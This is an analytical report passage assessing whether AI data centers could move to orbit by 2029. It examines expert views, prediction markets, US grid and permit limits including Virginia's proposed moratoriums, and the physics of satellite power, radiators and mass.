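Kathleen Curlee, who studies the US space economy at Georgetown University, called the idea "technologically not feasible at the moment" and did not think even 2030 or 2035 was possible. Josep Jornet, an engineering professor at Northeastern University, rejected the scale and the date. Jornet could imagine three to five satellites forming a tiny data center within two to three years, but argued that fiber on the ground would always be faster and more efficient than sending every prompt to orbit.

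Boon Ooi of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute objects to the cost of launching the solar panels, and estimates that each gigawatt requires about one square kilometer of them. That estimate is too low, because a square kilometer above the atmosphere receives only about 1.36 gigawatts of sunlight, and panels turn perhaps a third of it into electricity. Turyshev's design needs about 5.6 square kilometers for a gigawatt of computing. The larger area strengthens Ooi's objection because more panels would have to be launched.

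Jeff Thornburg is the most interesting of the four because he disputes only the date. He led the development of Starship's Raptor engine at SpaceX and now runs Portal Space Systems, a spacecraft company that would probably gain from a boom in orbit. He called the use of solar energy in orbit "a no-brainer" and warned against betting against Musk. But he expected at least three to five years before anything worked properly, and mass production only after 2030, while Musk's schedule requires it in 2028 and 2029. His doubts are better evidence than a rival's sarcasm because he knows the rocket and is sympathetic to the idea.

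Goldman summarizes the experts' view as "decades away", and its companion newsletter, *AI is running out of power* (2026), repeats the phrase. But none of the four specialists is quoted giving a figure in decades. Thornburg and Jornet are talking about the 2030s at the earliest, and only Curlee, who has doubts about 2035, suggests a much later date.

Some of the criticism has also weakened. Jornet pointed out that satellites need large batteries because they pass through Earth's shadow, but a dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of that problem. Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against stocks, mocked Starship's test flights because SpaceX did not intend them to reach a full orbit. But Starship reached orbit on its 14th flight, on September 28, and released 26 Starlink satellites, 凤凰网 reports. Thornburg's doubt about mass production has held up better because SpaceX has not yet launched an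 AI satellite.

Critics have paid less attention to Musk's other reason, permits. David T thinks permits favor the ground, because a company that meets resistance in one place can build its data center in another state or country, whereas SpaceX has to get its launch and radio licenses from a single government. That seems right for companies that are free to build abroad, although US controls on chip exports limit their choice of countries. Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won’t Be In Space Anytime Soon* is subtitled "We Don't Need to Leave the Earth Behind", which is the simplest statement of the case for staying. The think tank that publishes the magazine campaigns for abundant energy on Earth, so it has a cause to defend as well.

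### Prediction markets

The Kalshi contract that Benzinga reported at 15% in August pays out if a one-megawatt orbital data center is running before January 2029. Such a data center would weigh 59 tons at Turyshev's heaviest estimate, and Starship is supposed to carry 100 tons, so the bet is roughly on whether SpaceX can get one Starship load of AI satellites running in orbit by the end of 2028.

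Musk's claim requires far more capacity than Kalshi's threshold of one megawatt. If AI is to grow mainly in orbit, companies must add at least as much capacity there as a large company can add on land. The 10 gigawatts that Musk expects from SpaceX in 2027 would be 10,000 times the threshold. A "yes" would therefore be weak evidence for the 2029 claim. A "no" would be strong evidence against it, even though the contract ends just before 2029, because nobody could plausibly go from less than a megawatt to many gigawatts within a year.

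The 15% is low given SpaceX's schedule, so traders evidently expected a long delay. But they set that price before Starship reached orbit in September, so the chances may be higher now.

Kalshi's 39% chance of the same modest data center before 2035 is harder to believe, because nearly every expert mentioned here is more optimistic. Traders may doubt that a group of linked satellites would count as one data center, or they may not want to tie up money for eight years to correct a wrong price.

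Polymarket, another prediction market, uses a different test. Its contract pays out if someone successfully launches a spacecraft that carries at least 100 data-center-grade AI processors and is meant to provide computing services. In about May 2026, Polymarket's *AI data center in space by...?* showed a 32% chance of that by the end of 2027 and 9% by the end of 2026. These odds are weak evidence, since the 2027 contract had only 22 traders and $569 of bets, according to Struct, a site that tracks such markets. The contract might also settle as "no" even if SpaceX launches a working AI1 satellite on schedule in 2027, because the Nvidia computer on which SpaceX is basing the satellite has 72 graphics processors.

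### The premises in dispute

The table compares the three positions on the six premises of Musk's argument. The last row adds a premise he usually leaves unstated, that satellites could do the same AI work as data centers on land.

| Premise | Orbit in the 2030s or later | Orbit early for some jobs | Ground for the foreseeable future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for AI chips keeps growing fast | Accepts, but chip supply may limit growth | Accepts | Accepts |
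| Power and permits on land grow too slowly | Forethought rejects this for power | Accepts for power in many regions | Son rejects; Thornburg takes the worry seriously |
| Near-constant sunlight favors orbit | Accepts | Accepts, but finds it insufficient | Son thinks it saves too little |
| Radiators can remove the heat | Forethought accepts | Accepts, at a high cost in weight | Jornet calls it unresolved |
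| Starship flies cheaply and very often by 2029 | Rejects as too early, though Forethought's range begins in 2029 | Sets no date; requires very low launch costs | Altman and Thornburg reject |
| Factories mass-produce AI satellites by 2029 | No clear position | Sets no date | Thornburg rejects |
| Satellites can do the same AI work as land | Forethought rejects for the early years | Rejects | Jornet and Son reject |

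## Whether electricity and permits on land will run short by 2029

World electricity use will grow by 3.6% in 2026, according to *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The world uses very roughly 28,000 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), so this growth equals about 115 gigawatts of constant demand. All the AI chips that factories are likely to make in 2027 would need less than half of that. Musk's forecast of a shortage would therefore be hard to defend if it were about the world's total energy supply.

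Data centers need firm power, which is available at every hour, including a windless winter evening. It is scarcer than electricity in general, and a power line has to bring it to the right site. Surplus solar power in west Texas at noon can't supply a data center in Virginia after dark. Musk's forecast that AI computing must move to space depends on a shortage of permits and of firm power connected to the sites that need it.

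### How a data center gets its power

A US data center developer usually starts by asking the local utility for a connection. The request joins a queue while the utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load. If they can't, the utility has to build new ones, which requires approval from regulators and often leads to disputes with landowners. The site also needs circuit breakers and high-voltage transformers, which step the voltage down to a level the building can use. Someone has to build enough power plants, and the town or county has to approve the data center. Much of this work can go on at the same time, so the slowest item determines when the data center can open.

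李's *SemiAnalysis：美国电网容量2027年或转负，AI数据中心被迫走向"自备电源"时代* summarizes a report on the US grid by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual data centers and power plants. Transformers, gas turbines and breakers currently take three to four years to arrive, and a gas plant takes four to six years to build. Some utilities promised developers hundreds of megawatts for 2027, then moved the date to 2029 or later, often without owing anything for the delay. A utility that starts on a gas plant now will probably not have it running before the end of 2030.

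Turyshev gives a formula that separates energy from firm power. New power plants have to pass two tests, and the harder one determines how much capacity the grid needs:

Required capacity = average load × the larger of 1/(χ × CF) and 1/(χ × LF × CC)

CF is the capacity factor, a plant's average output as a share of its maximum. CC is the capacity credit, the share of that maximum that grid operators can count on in the most difficult hour. LF is the data center's average load divided by its peak load, and χ is the share of the new power that the lines can carry to the site.

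Suppose, for illustration, that a data center averages 1 gigawatt with an LF of 0.8, the lines are perfect (χ = 1), and the only new plants are solar farms with a capacity factor of 25%. The data center then needs 4 gigawatts of panels to cover its energy use over the year. If the most difficult hour falls on a summer afternoon, when solar might get a credit of 50%, 2.5 gigawatts would pass the second test, so 4 are enough. If it falls on a winter evening and the credit drops to 5%, the data center needs 25 gigawatts. The yearly energy is the same in both cases, so a country can build a lot of solar and still have to turn data centers away.

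### What the forecasts add up to

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimated that the country's data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 and would use 325 to 580 in 2028. Turyshev converts those totals into average load by dividing them by the 8,760 hours in a year, which gives 20.1 gigawatts for 2023 and 37.1 to 66.2 for 2028. Average load would therefore grow by 17 to 46 gigawatts over five years, or 3.4 to 9.2 a year.

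Average load understates what companies have to build, because data centers rarely run at full power. If they average half of their rated power, the upper figure of 9.2 gigawatts means about 18 gigawatts of new capacity a year. That is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of 21 gigawatts of new US data center demand in 2026. But SemiAnalysis expects the yearly figure to reach 84 gigawatts by 2030, and if that forecast is right, the laboratory's range is out of date.

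| What is growing | Gigawatts a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US data centers, average load, 2023–2028 | 3.4 to 9.2 | Berkeley Lab, converted by Turyshev |
| New US data center demand | 21 in 2026, 84 in 2030 | SemiAnalysis, in 李 |
| North American summer peak, all users, next ten years | About 22 | NERC |
| North American summer capacity, past year | 58 | NERC |
| Firm capacity on the US grid | About 15, then over 20 by about 2030 | SemiAnalysis, in 李 |

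The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) oversees the reliability of the continent's main grids. In 2022 it expected summer peak demand to grow by 55 gigawatts over ten years. Its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* raised that forecast to 224 gigawatts. Utility Dive reports that new data centers account for most of the expected growth. NERC's chief executive, Robb (2026), warned Congress in March that 13 of NERC's 23 areas face problems meeting demand over the next decade.

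Actual peaks have risen much more slowly. According to Utility Dive, NERC expected a peak of about 865 gigawatts this summer, up from about 842 in 2023, an increase of less than 8 gigawatts a year. Developers often ask several utilities about the same project, so forecasts based on those requests can count one data center more than once. NERC finds data center connections hard to forecast. Its 224-gigawatt forecast is probably too high, but not by enough to eliminate the problem.

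The grid is gaining a lot of capacity, but much of it cannot be relied on at all hours. Solar was the largest part of the 58 gigawatts that NERC counted as new summer capacity, but 30.5 gigawatts of new panels added only 16.4 at the hour of peak demand, according to the energy company GridBeyond. The grid also gained over 16 gigawatts of batteries, which typically run for a few hours. *2026 Summer Energy Market and Electric Reliability Assessment* (2026), from the federal energy regulator FERC, puts the year's new summer capacity even higher, at 75 gigawatts. It also warns that the risk of shortfalls is increasing in spring, fall and winter.

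SemiAnalysis discounts new plants for this reason and estimates about 15 gigawatts of firm capacity a year, which data centers must share with factories and homes. It expects the US grid's spare capacity for large new loads to fall below zero as early as 2027. Its researchers reviewed about 40,000 generators and found less than 10 gigawatts a year of new gas plants in 2026 and 2027, with more only from 2028. This is the best evidence for Musk's premise. Gartner, a consulting firm, also thinks access to power could become the limit on AI by 2030, according to Amir (2026), in *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*.

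Worldwide, data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025, while total electricity use grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Jones (2026) reports in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* that AI-focused data centers used 50% more. The IEA expects AI data centers to triple their electricity use by 2030, or about 25% growth a year, whereas Musk told analysts in August that demand for AI was at least tripling every year.

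The IEA barely raised its central forecast for 2030 from last year's, despite the boom in spending, because energy equipment and chips are in short supply, according to its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). It sees more room for a surprise after 2030, once manufacturers have expanded. So the IEA agrees with Musk that bottlenecks are holding AI back, but it expects them to ease at about the time he expects them to become decisive.

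### The 15 gigawatts that could not be switched on

On August 29, two weeks after the post about 2029, Musk wrote on X that about 15 gigawatts of the AI compute made in 2027 "cannot be turned on in 2027". He called this the "consensus estimate". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (2026) has the full post, in which Musk added that the problem was "harder than just finding power". Companies also have to build transformers, wiring, liquid cooling, networking and huge chillers, which cool the water.

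The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn set out the numbers behind the post in *马斯克：2027年生产的AI算力，或许无法在2027年真正通电上线*. By these numbers, factories will make 45 to 50 gigawatts of AI chips in 2027, and new data centers will be able to run 28 to 40 gigawatts of them, with 33 as the central figure. Subtracting 33 from the middle of the chip range gives a shortfall of 14.5 gigawatts, hence "about 15". But the shortfall could be anywhere from 5 to 22 gigawatts within the same ranges, so the estimate is much less certain than Musk made it sound.

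Nearly all of the gap is in North America, which would receive 33 to 35 gigawatts of chips and have room for about 20. By subtraction from the world totals, other regions would receive about 13.5 gigawatts and have room for 13. According to Wallstreetcn, the US generates enough electricity but has difficulty getting it to data centers in time. The obstacles it lists are grid connection queues, transformers, switchgear, transmission, permits and the wait for gas turbines.

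The forecasts differ too much for Musk's word "consensus" to be accurate. In October, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) predicted in *Datacenters 2027* that the world would add 50 gigawatts of data centers in 2027, enough on paper for every chip in the estimate. (This is Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster who interviewed Musk.) They think chips could run short instead. The investor Brad Gerstner expected only about 25 gigawatts, which would leave 20 to 25 gigawatts of chips idle. SemiAnalysis sells its data to people who invest in the boom, but it counts actual buildings, while Gerstner called his number a hunch. SemiAnalysis found over 24 gigawatts at 40 campuses, all due in 2027 and most of them more than half finished, so Gerstner's figure would require almost all the remaining sites to fail.

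Three days after the post, Musk gave a speech to the G20, the group of large economies, and shared a summary written by his company's chatbot. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Musk warns G20 of a 15 gigawatt AI power shortfall by 2027* (2026) reproduces the summary, in which "about 15" gigawatts became "at least" 15 and the whole gap became a "shortfall of power". The original post is the better guide, because cooling has been a real limit even at Musk's own sites. Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images suggested Colossus II had only 350 megawatts of cooling when Musk was describing it as a gigawatt data center.

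Leaving chips idle also delays their use more than it wastes them. At 33 gigawatts a year, data centers would clear a 15-gigawatt backlog in five or six months if no new chips arrived. New chips will keep arriving, but the backlog becomes a lasting problem only if chip production keeps growing faster than data center capacity.

### Which of these bottlenecks orbit avoids

| Bottleneck on land | What happens in orbit |
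|---|---|
| Grid queue and transmission lines | Disappears |
| Gas turbines and power plants | Disappears, but each satellite has to carry its own solar panels |
| High-voltage transformers | Disappears, although satellites still need smaller power electronics |
| Chillers | Disappears, and radiators take their place |
| Liquid cooling | Remains, because something has to carry heat from the chips to the radiators |
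| Wiring | Remains, but workers do it in a factory |
| Networking | Remains, with lasers for connections between satellites |
| Local permits | Disappears, and launch and radio licenses take their place |

Moving to orbit helps most with the items that take longest on land: the queue, the turbines and the transformers. But of the five things Musk named on August 29, only the transformers and chillers really go away. Turyshev argues more generally that moving to orbit replaces one set of limits with another.

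Factory assembly may help, because electricians are scarce at large building sites and a production line can repeat the same wiring thousands of times. But a company could also build complete data center modules in a factory and truck them to Texas, so factory assembly isn't much of an argument for space.

None of this helps with the 15 gigawatts of chips made in 2027, the year SpaceX hopes to launch its first AI satellite.

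### Virginia's proposed moratoriums

Virginia is the best place to test Musk's claim about permits, because it has more than 680 data centers operating or planned. In February, the state's legislators had no intention of stopping the boom "even temporarily", according to Virginia Mercury's *Virginia legislators cast a wide net on energy* (2026). By October, several of them had filed bills to stop it at least temporarily.

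State senator Russet Perry released the strictest-looking draft on October 13. Her bill, SB843, would stop local governments from approving any data center that needs a rezoning, a special permit or a site plan. The ban would run from July 1, 2027 to July 1, 2030, according to Potomac Local News' *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (2026). The bill would also stop the state from approving grid connections and on-site generation for data centers, so developers couldn't get around the ban by using their own gas turbines. Perry complained that the industry had grown "unchecked and without guardrails" while families' electric bills rose.

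Opposition comes from both parties. Perry and her co-sponsor Danica Roem are Democrats. Glen Sturtevant, a Republican senator, asked Governor Abigail Spanberger to issue an executive order halting approvals, WTKR reports. On October 24, hundreds of people rallied in Richmond for a moratorium (Nwoko, 2026, *Rally in Richmond to stop Virginia data centers*).

If SB843 passed, Virginia would approve no new data centers in 2029. That is almost exactly what Musk predicted, in the state where it would matter most. But the legislature won't take up the moratorium bills until January, and supporters haven't settled on one of the several versions (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers*, 2026). In September, Spanberger stopped short of backing a moratorium (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, *Spanberger takes aim at data center secrecy*, 2026). Developers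 would also have more than eight months between the bill's release and its start date to collect approvals, and many would surely hurry to do so.

Sturtevant complained in WHRO's *Does Virginia need a moratorium on data center construction and development?* (2026) that developers who no longer feel welcome in Northern Virginia are moving toward his district in the center of the state. A statewide ban would presumably push them to other states in the same way.

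Virginia has also considered charging data centers more without banning them. During this year's budget dispute, the state Senate proposed a fee of $35 to $45 per kilowatt on their diesel generators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*. A site with a gigawatt of generators would owe $35 million to $45 million, which is small compared with the tens of billions of dollars it costs to build a gigawatt of AI computing.

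Voters elsewhere are at least as hostile. In 2026, up to mid-November, they decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers and chose to limit development in 46 (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). These votes cover small areas, and some are only advisory. Backers of a statewide Ohio amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts failed to collect enough signatures but are aiming for November 2027 (Montminy, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*). A New York bill would pause sites of 20 megawatts or more for at least three years (S&P Global, 2026).

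So far, the opposition has redirected construction more than reduced it. VPM News (2026) reports that the research firm Data Center Watch counted 20 projects, worth an estimated $98 billion, that opponents and tax changes blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. Yet SemiAnalysis said its forecasts for 2026 had moved by only about 1% to 5% in six months, in reply to news stories claiming that half of the data centers due in the US that year faced cancellation. But those forecasts cover sites that won approval before the backlash. The refusals of 2026 will mostly affect openings in 2028 and 2029, so Musk may be more right about permits than the construction figures suggest. Permit politics can also shift faster than any grid can improve or worsen, as Virginia's legislators showed by changing their minds in only eight months.

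### Ways around the grid

When the grid has no spare capacity, data center companies most often generate power on site, usually by burning gas. SemiAnalysis expects more than half of new US data centers to do this from 2028. Companies will pay more for power that comes sooner, because each month of delay loses them a lot of revenue. Some also accept less reliability. The traditional standard of 99.999% allows about five minutes without power a year. Lowering it to 99.9% would allow almost nine hours and require far less backup equipment.

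SpaceX, the leading example, has raised its plan for 2027 from 10 gigawatts on land to about 13, according to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026). It got Colossus running early with truck-mounted turbines. This approach also has limits, because every buyer faces the same long waiting lists for large turbines, and the gas plant at Colossus has drawn a lawsuit under the federal Clean Air Act. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that the US Justice Department has intervened to keep the plant running, so the federal government is helping to keep this approach available.

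Solar panels with batteries avoid both the wait for turbines and the smoke, but the batteries must last through the night. SpaceX is installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries at Colossus II, which could become the largest such installation in the world. They would run a gigawatt of computing for about six hours, while a winter night lasts around fourteen. Several cloudy days would require even more storage. A site could add more batteries and keep some gas engines for bad weeks, as Forethought recommends. This would cost more than a grid connection, but companies already have the technology.

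Utilities can connect more data centers without building plants just for peak hours if the data centers agree to use less power during the few hours a year when the grid is most strained. This is called demand response. It has grown 54.9% in Texas since last summer but fallen 13.3% in New England, according to Utility Dive. A training run can pause for an afternoon far more easily than a chatbot can. SemiAnalysis expects on-site power to matter more than demand response, which is probably right for AI companies because idle chips are expensive.

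Companies can also build in other countries, though not in all of them. The IET, an engineering society, notes that 140 proposed data centers in Britain could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand. China has the most room to build. Musk said at Davos that it was deploying over 1,000 gigawatts of solar a year, according to Business Today. That figure is closer to what Chinese factories can make than to what the country installs, but China still installs far more than America does. US export controls keep most American AI companies from using that power.

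Companies still plan to build on land. Synergy Research Group estimates that known projects would add about 45 gigawatts of computing in the US, and it expects total US capacity to double by mid-2029 despite the trouble over power and public opinion (*Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon*, 2026). Plans often slip, but the US would still be adding data centers throughout 2029 if these slipped by a year. SemiAnalysis counts 60 gigawatts already under construction worldwide.

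### Closed to growth, or slower and dearer

For new AI data centers on land to be blocked in 2029, the grid would have to be full and the ways around it would have to fail too. Moratoriums like SB843, which would also ban on-site generation, would have to spread to most of the states with cheap gas and open land. Turbine and battery makers would have to fall far behind on their orders. Countries that can legally buy American chips would have to turn data centers away, and chips would have to stay plentiful throughout. Any one of these is possible, but they are very unlikely to all happen within three years.

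It would take much less to make growth slower and more expensive, and this has already begun in parts of the US. Musk's argument also becomes stronger at larger scales. According to Wccftech, he has pointed out that the US uses half a terawatt of electricity on average, so a terawatt of AI computing would need twice as much as the country uses now. Supplying that much power on land would be extraordinarily hard. But he told the G20 that chip production was rising by about 40 to 50%. If it rises that much every year from the 2027 estimate, the world won't make a terawatt of AI chips a year until the mid-2030s.

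The comparison to watch is between the gigawatts of AI computing that companies switch on each year on land and the gigawatts of AI chips made that year. The estimate Musk cited for 2027 is 33 gigawatts switched on and about 47 gigawatts of chips made. At his growth rates, chip production would reach 93 to 107 gigawatts in 2029.

| Switched on land in 2029 | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| About 100 GW | No shortage of places for chips |
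| About 50 GW, with many chips idle | Growth on land has stalled, which fits a loose reading of "only" |
| Close to zero, with chips piling up | Land is closed, as a literal reading of "only" requires |

If data centers on land added 50 gigawatts of capacity, that would still be more than thirteen times what one Starship flight a day could carry at SpaceX's own target weight. If they added little capacity and no chips sat idle, that wouldn't support Musk's forecast, because it would suggest a chip shortage or a slump in demand.

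## Whether satellites can power, cool and protect AI chips at low mass

A shortage of power on land would help SpaceX only if its satellites were light enough to launch in large numbers. Each satellite must carry its own power and cooling systems, plus protection for chips designed to work under an atmosphere. Engineers largely agree on the physics, but published estimates of the weight range from about 9 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt delivered to the chips.

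### From sunlight to waste heat

AI1's panels convert about 18% of the sunlight that reaches them in orbit into electricity, or 250 of roughly 1,361 watts per square meter, and can produce 150 kilowatts in total, according to Quartz (2026). That output requires 600 square meters of panels, a little more than the area of two tennis courts. The panels reflect the rest of the sunlight or give it off as heat from their own surfaces, so it doesn't reach the radiator.

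The chips get an average of 120 of the 150 kilowatts the panels produce. This leaves 30 for pumps, lasers, steering and electrical losses, the same 25% allowance that Turyshev makes in his design. At AI1's peak of 150 kilowatts, the chips would use all the panels' output, so the peaks presumably draw on a battery and can't last long.

Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. Pumps circulate a liquid that carries the heat from the chips to the radiator. TechSpot reports that AI1 has up to 110 square meters of radiators, with spare pumping loops and shielding against tiny meteoroids. TechSpot considers ammonia a more plausible coolant than water.

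A satellite in an ordinary orbit 550 kilometers up can spend 36 minutes of every 95 in Earth's shadow, so it needs batteries and extra panels to charge them. With batteries that store 200 watt-hours per kilogram, these add about 15 kilograms per kilowatt by Turyshev's formulas, which is more than SpaceX's whole target. A dawn-dusk orbit avoids nearly all of this added weight. Turyshev treats such an orbit at 600 kilometers as free of shadow, which is slightly optimistic. Because Earth's axis is tilted, a satellite there crosses the shadow for up to about 20 minutes per orbit during roughly three months of the year. The operator could let the chips idle then and lose a few percent of the year's computing, and Turyshev's sizing already allows for 5% less sunlight.

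### How hot the radiator has to run

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface radiates:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the radiating area in square meters, and T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The emissivity, ε, is the power the surface radiates as a fraction of what a perfect radiator would emit at the same temperature, from 0 to 1. σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.

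The fourth power is what makes temperature so valuable. A radiator that is 10% hotter, measured in kelvins, gives off 46% more heat from each square meter, so it can be about a third smaller. For 150 kilowatts of heat, a flat panel that radiates from both faces with an emissivity of 0.9 needs these areas:

| Radiator temperature | Heat from each square meter of face | Panel area for 150 kW |
|---|---|---|
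| 300 K (27 °C) | 413 W | 181 m² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 766 W | 98 m² |
| 400 K (127 °C) | 1,306 W | 57 m² |

AI1's 110 square meters fall between the first two rows. Two faces make 220 square meters of radiating surface, and solving the equation for 150 kilowatts gives 340 K, or 67 °C. (If the 110 square meters counted both faces together, the radiator would have to run at 404 K, which is hotter than the chips can stand. SpaceX must mean the area of the panel.)

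The radiator also absorbs heat, and it has to get rid of that too. In a dawn-dusk orbit the Sun stays on one side of the satellite, so SpaceX can keep the radiator edge-on to it and avoid most direct sunlight. The Earth is harder to avoid, since it fills much of the sky and glows in the infrared. Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026), in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, calculated that this adds about 34 watts per square meter to a face turned away from the Sun at 600 kilometers. Turyshev allows 150 watts per square meter for everything the radiator absorbs, including sunlight reflected from the Earth and heat from the satellite's other parts. Applied to both faces of AI1's radiator, those figures give the following temperatures:

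| Heat from the satellite | Nothing absorbed | 34 W/m² absorbed | 150 W/m² absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kW | 48 °C | 53 °C | 69 °C |
| 150 kW | 67 °C | 71 °C | 84 °C |

Heat only flows from hot to cold, so the chips must be hotter than the coolant and the coolant hotter than the radiator. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) quotes a January post on X in which Musk wrote that GPUs, the processors used for AI, are designed to operate at 370 K, or 97 °C. That may be true of the chip, but the radiator must be cooler. A radiator at 370 K would need only 78 square meters, and AI1's is considerably bigger, so SpaceX's engineers evidently assumed a lower radiator temperature.

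Gaalema and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's Rubin chips, which normally use coolant at 45 °C, could use it at up to about 60 °C before having to slow down to avoid overheating. At that temperature, chips tuned for the warmer coolant would run about 14% slower and use 29% more energy for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced. These figures are extrapolated from a single published operating point, so the exact limit is uncertain. Only two of the six temperatures in the table are below 60 °C. AI1's radiator looks about the right size for 120 kilowatts of heat if SpaceX keeps it well shaded, and somewhat small for 150 kilowatts.

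The upgraded satellite, with 175 kilowatts of computing on average and 250 at peak, can't use the same radiator. Even without absorbing any heat from outside, that radiator would reach 80 °C at 175 kilowatts and 113 °C at 250. To stay at 67 °C during a long peak, the satellite would need about 183 square meters of radiator. It would also need 1,000 square meters of solar panels instead of 600, assuming the same output per square meter.

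### Chips with stacked memory

AI processors share a package with stacks of memory chips, which tolerate less heat than the processor does. *Space-CIM* (Mugdho, Hasan and Wang, 2026) simulated a processor modeled on Nvidia's older A100 and surrounded by six memory stacks. The A100 normally draws 400 watts. When the radiator could remove only 200 watts, a hotspot at the processor warmed the neighboring memory past its safe limit of 85 °C, even though the package as a whole stayed within 200 watts. Running safely required cutting the processor's clock speed by more than half.

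Mugdho and colleagues propose chips that calculate inside the memory, which spreads the heat evenly. In the simulation, these chips did up to 40 times as much work as the A100 under the tightest cooling limit. But the size of that advantage depends on a very pessimistic assumption that the radiator removes only 100 watts per square meter. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, one face at 85 °C gives off about 840 watts per square meter. AI1's published figures imply nearly 1,400 watts per square meter of panel, counting both faces, so the simulation is a poor guide to how much AI1's chips would have to slow down.

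The memory limit matters for AI1. In the table's worst case, with 150 kilowatts of heat and 150 watts absorbed per square meter, the radiator runs at 84 °C. Memory with a limit of 85 °C would then have almost no margin, because it has to be warmer than the radiator that cools it.

### Why the weight estimates differ

SpaceX's product page doesn't give AI1's mass, but it lists a "vehicle efficiency" of 70 kilowatts per ton, or about 14 kilograms per kilowatt. The satellite weighs about 2.1 tons if that figure is based on peak power, and about 1.7 tons if it is based on average power. At 2.1 tons, the mass per kilowatt of sustained computing would be nearly 18 kilograms. Either way, AI1 exceeds the 10 kilograms per kilowatt in Musk's million-ton calculation, so that calculation applies to a later satellite that is lighter per kilowatt.

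Turyshev's estimate is far higher. His satellite would deliver one megawatt to its chips, using 5,640 square meters of solar panels and 2,500 square meters of radiator. The panels would weigh 16.9 kilograms per kilowatt and the radiator 12.5. The satellite would need no storage batteries in its dawn-dusk orbit, so power and cooling would total 29.4 kilograms per kilowatt. The frame, engines, propellant, lasers, shielding and chip housings would add another 5 to 30, bringing the total to 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt.

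The disagreement comes mostly from how much each square meter weighs, rather than from the areas. Per megawatt of average computing, AI1 would have 5,000 square meters of panels and about 1,800 of radiating surface, not much less than in Turyshev's design. Turyshev assumes that the solar panels produce 100 watts per kilogram, which means they weigh 3 kilograms per square meter. At that weight, AI1's panels alone would come to 1.8 tons. With 110 square meters of radiator at his 5 kilograms per square meter, the satellite would weigh over 2.1 tons without any chips.

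The table breaks down the estimates in kilograms per kilowatt. The middle column combines the lightest panels and radiators in Turyshev's ranges with his lowest figure for everything else. The last column uses the most optimistic published figures for panels and radiators and shows how little 10 kg/kW would leave for everything else.

| Part of the satellite | Turyshev's base case | Lightest values in his ranges | What 10 kg/kW would take |
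|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 16.9 (100 W/kg) | 10.3 (165 W/kg) | 3.4 (500 W/kg) |
| Radiators | 12.5 (100 W of heat per kg) | 5.0 (250 W/kg) | 3.5 (360 W/kg) |
| Everything else | 5 to 30 | 5 | 3.1 |
| Total | 34 to 59 | 20 | 10 |

The 500 watts per kilogram comes from Gaalema and colleagues, who put existing satellites below 100. The 360 is the upper end of Forethought's estimate that carbon-fiber panels with special coatings could shed 170 to 360 watts of heat per kilogram. Radiators of the International Space Station's generation shed about 13. Prototype panels have shown the necessary material properties, but nobody has deployed such a radiator at the size an orbital data center needs.

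With both of those, a satellite with 120 kilowatts of computing would have about 370 kilograms left for everything else. A comparable Nvidia rack on the ground weighs roughly 1.4 tons. Much of that is steel frame, power supplies and connectors that SpaceX could replace or leave out, but cutting three-quarters of the weight and also fitting the engines and propellant within the 370 kilograms would be a remarkable piece of engineering.

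Turyshev may be too pessimistic about radiators. His formula includes heat radiated from only one side of a panel, so a panel that radiated from both sides and still weighed 5 kilograms per square meter would halve the radiator mass he calculates. In one example, he also adds about 5 kilograms per kilowatt for gateway satellites that handle traffic with the ground, a job Starlink would do for AI1.

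However, the chance that a radiator escapes puncture by debris falls exponentially with its area and its time in orbit. At an illustrative rate of one puncture every ten years on average for a radiator of AI1's size, about 39% of satellites would be punctured at least once over a five-year life. An operator with thousands of satellites therefore has to divide each radiator into sections that valves can shut off, which adds weight.

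Starlink satellites are the best check on these numbers, because they have flown. Estimates of the V2 mini's power output range from 28 to 40 kilowatts, but its panel area is better known. Van Berkel lists a V2 mini at 800 kilograms with 100 square meters of panels. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) gives 575 kilograms and about 105 square meters for a lighter version. A whole Starlink satellite therefore weighs 5.5 to 8 kilograms per square meter of panel. AI1, at 2.1 tons, would weigh about 3.6 kilograms per square meter, even though it also carries a rack of AI chips and a much larger radiator.

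SpaceX can save weight by leaving out the large antennas that Starlink uses to serve customers, and it calls the AI satellites "more streamlined". Turyshev's upper figure of 59 kilograms per kilowatt also looks too high given SpaceX's record, since Google estimates that the lighter V2 mini weighs about 20 kilograms per kilowatt of solar power. The first AI satellites will probably weigh between 15 and 30 kilograms per kilowatt of sustained computing. They could be built at that weight, but launching them would take one and a half to three times as many rocket flights as Musk's calculation assumes.

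### Solar cells, chips and radiator in one panel

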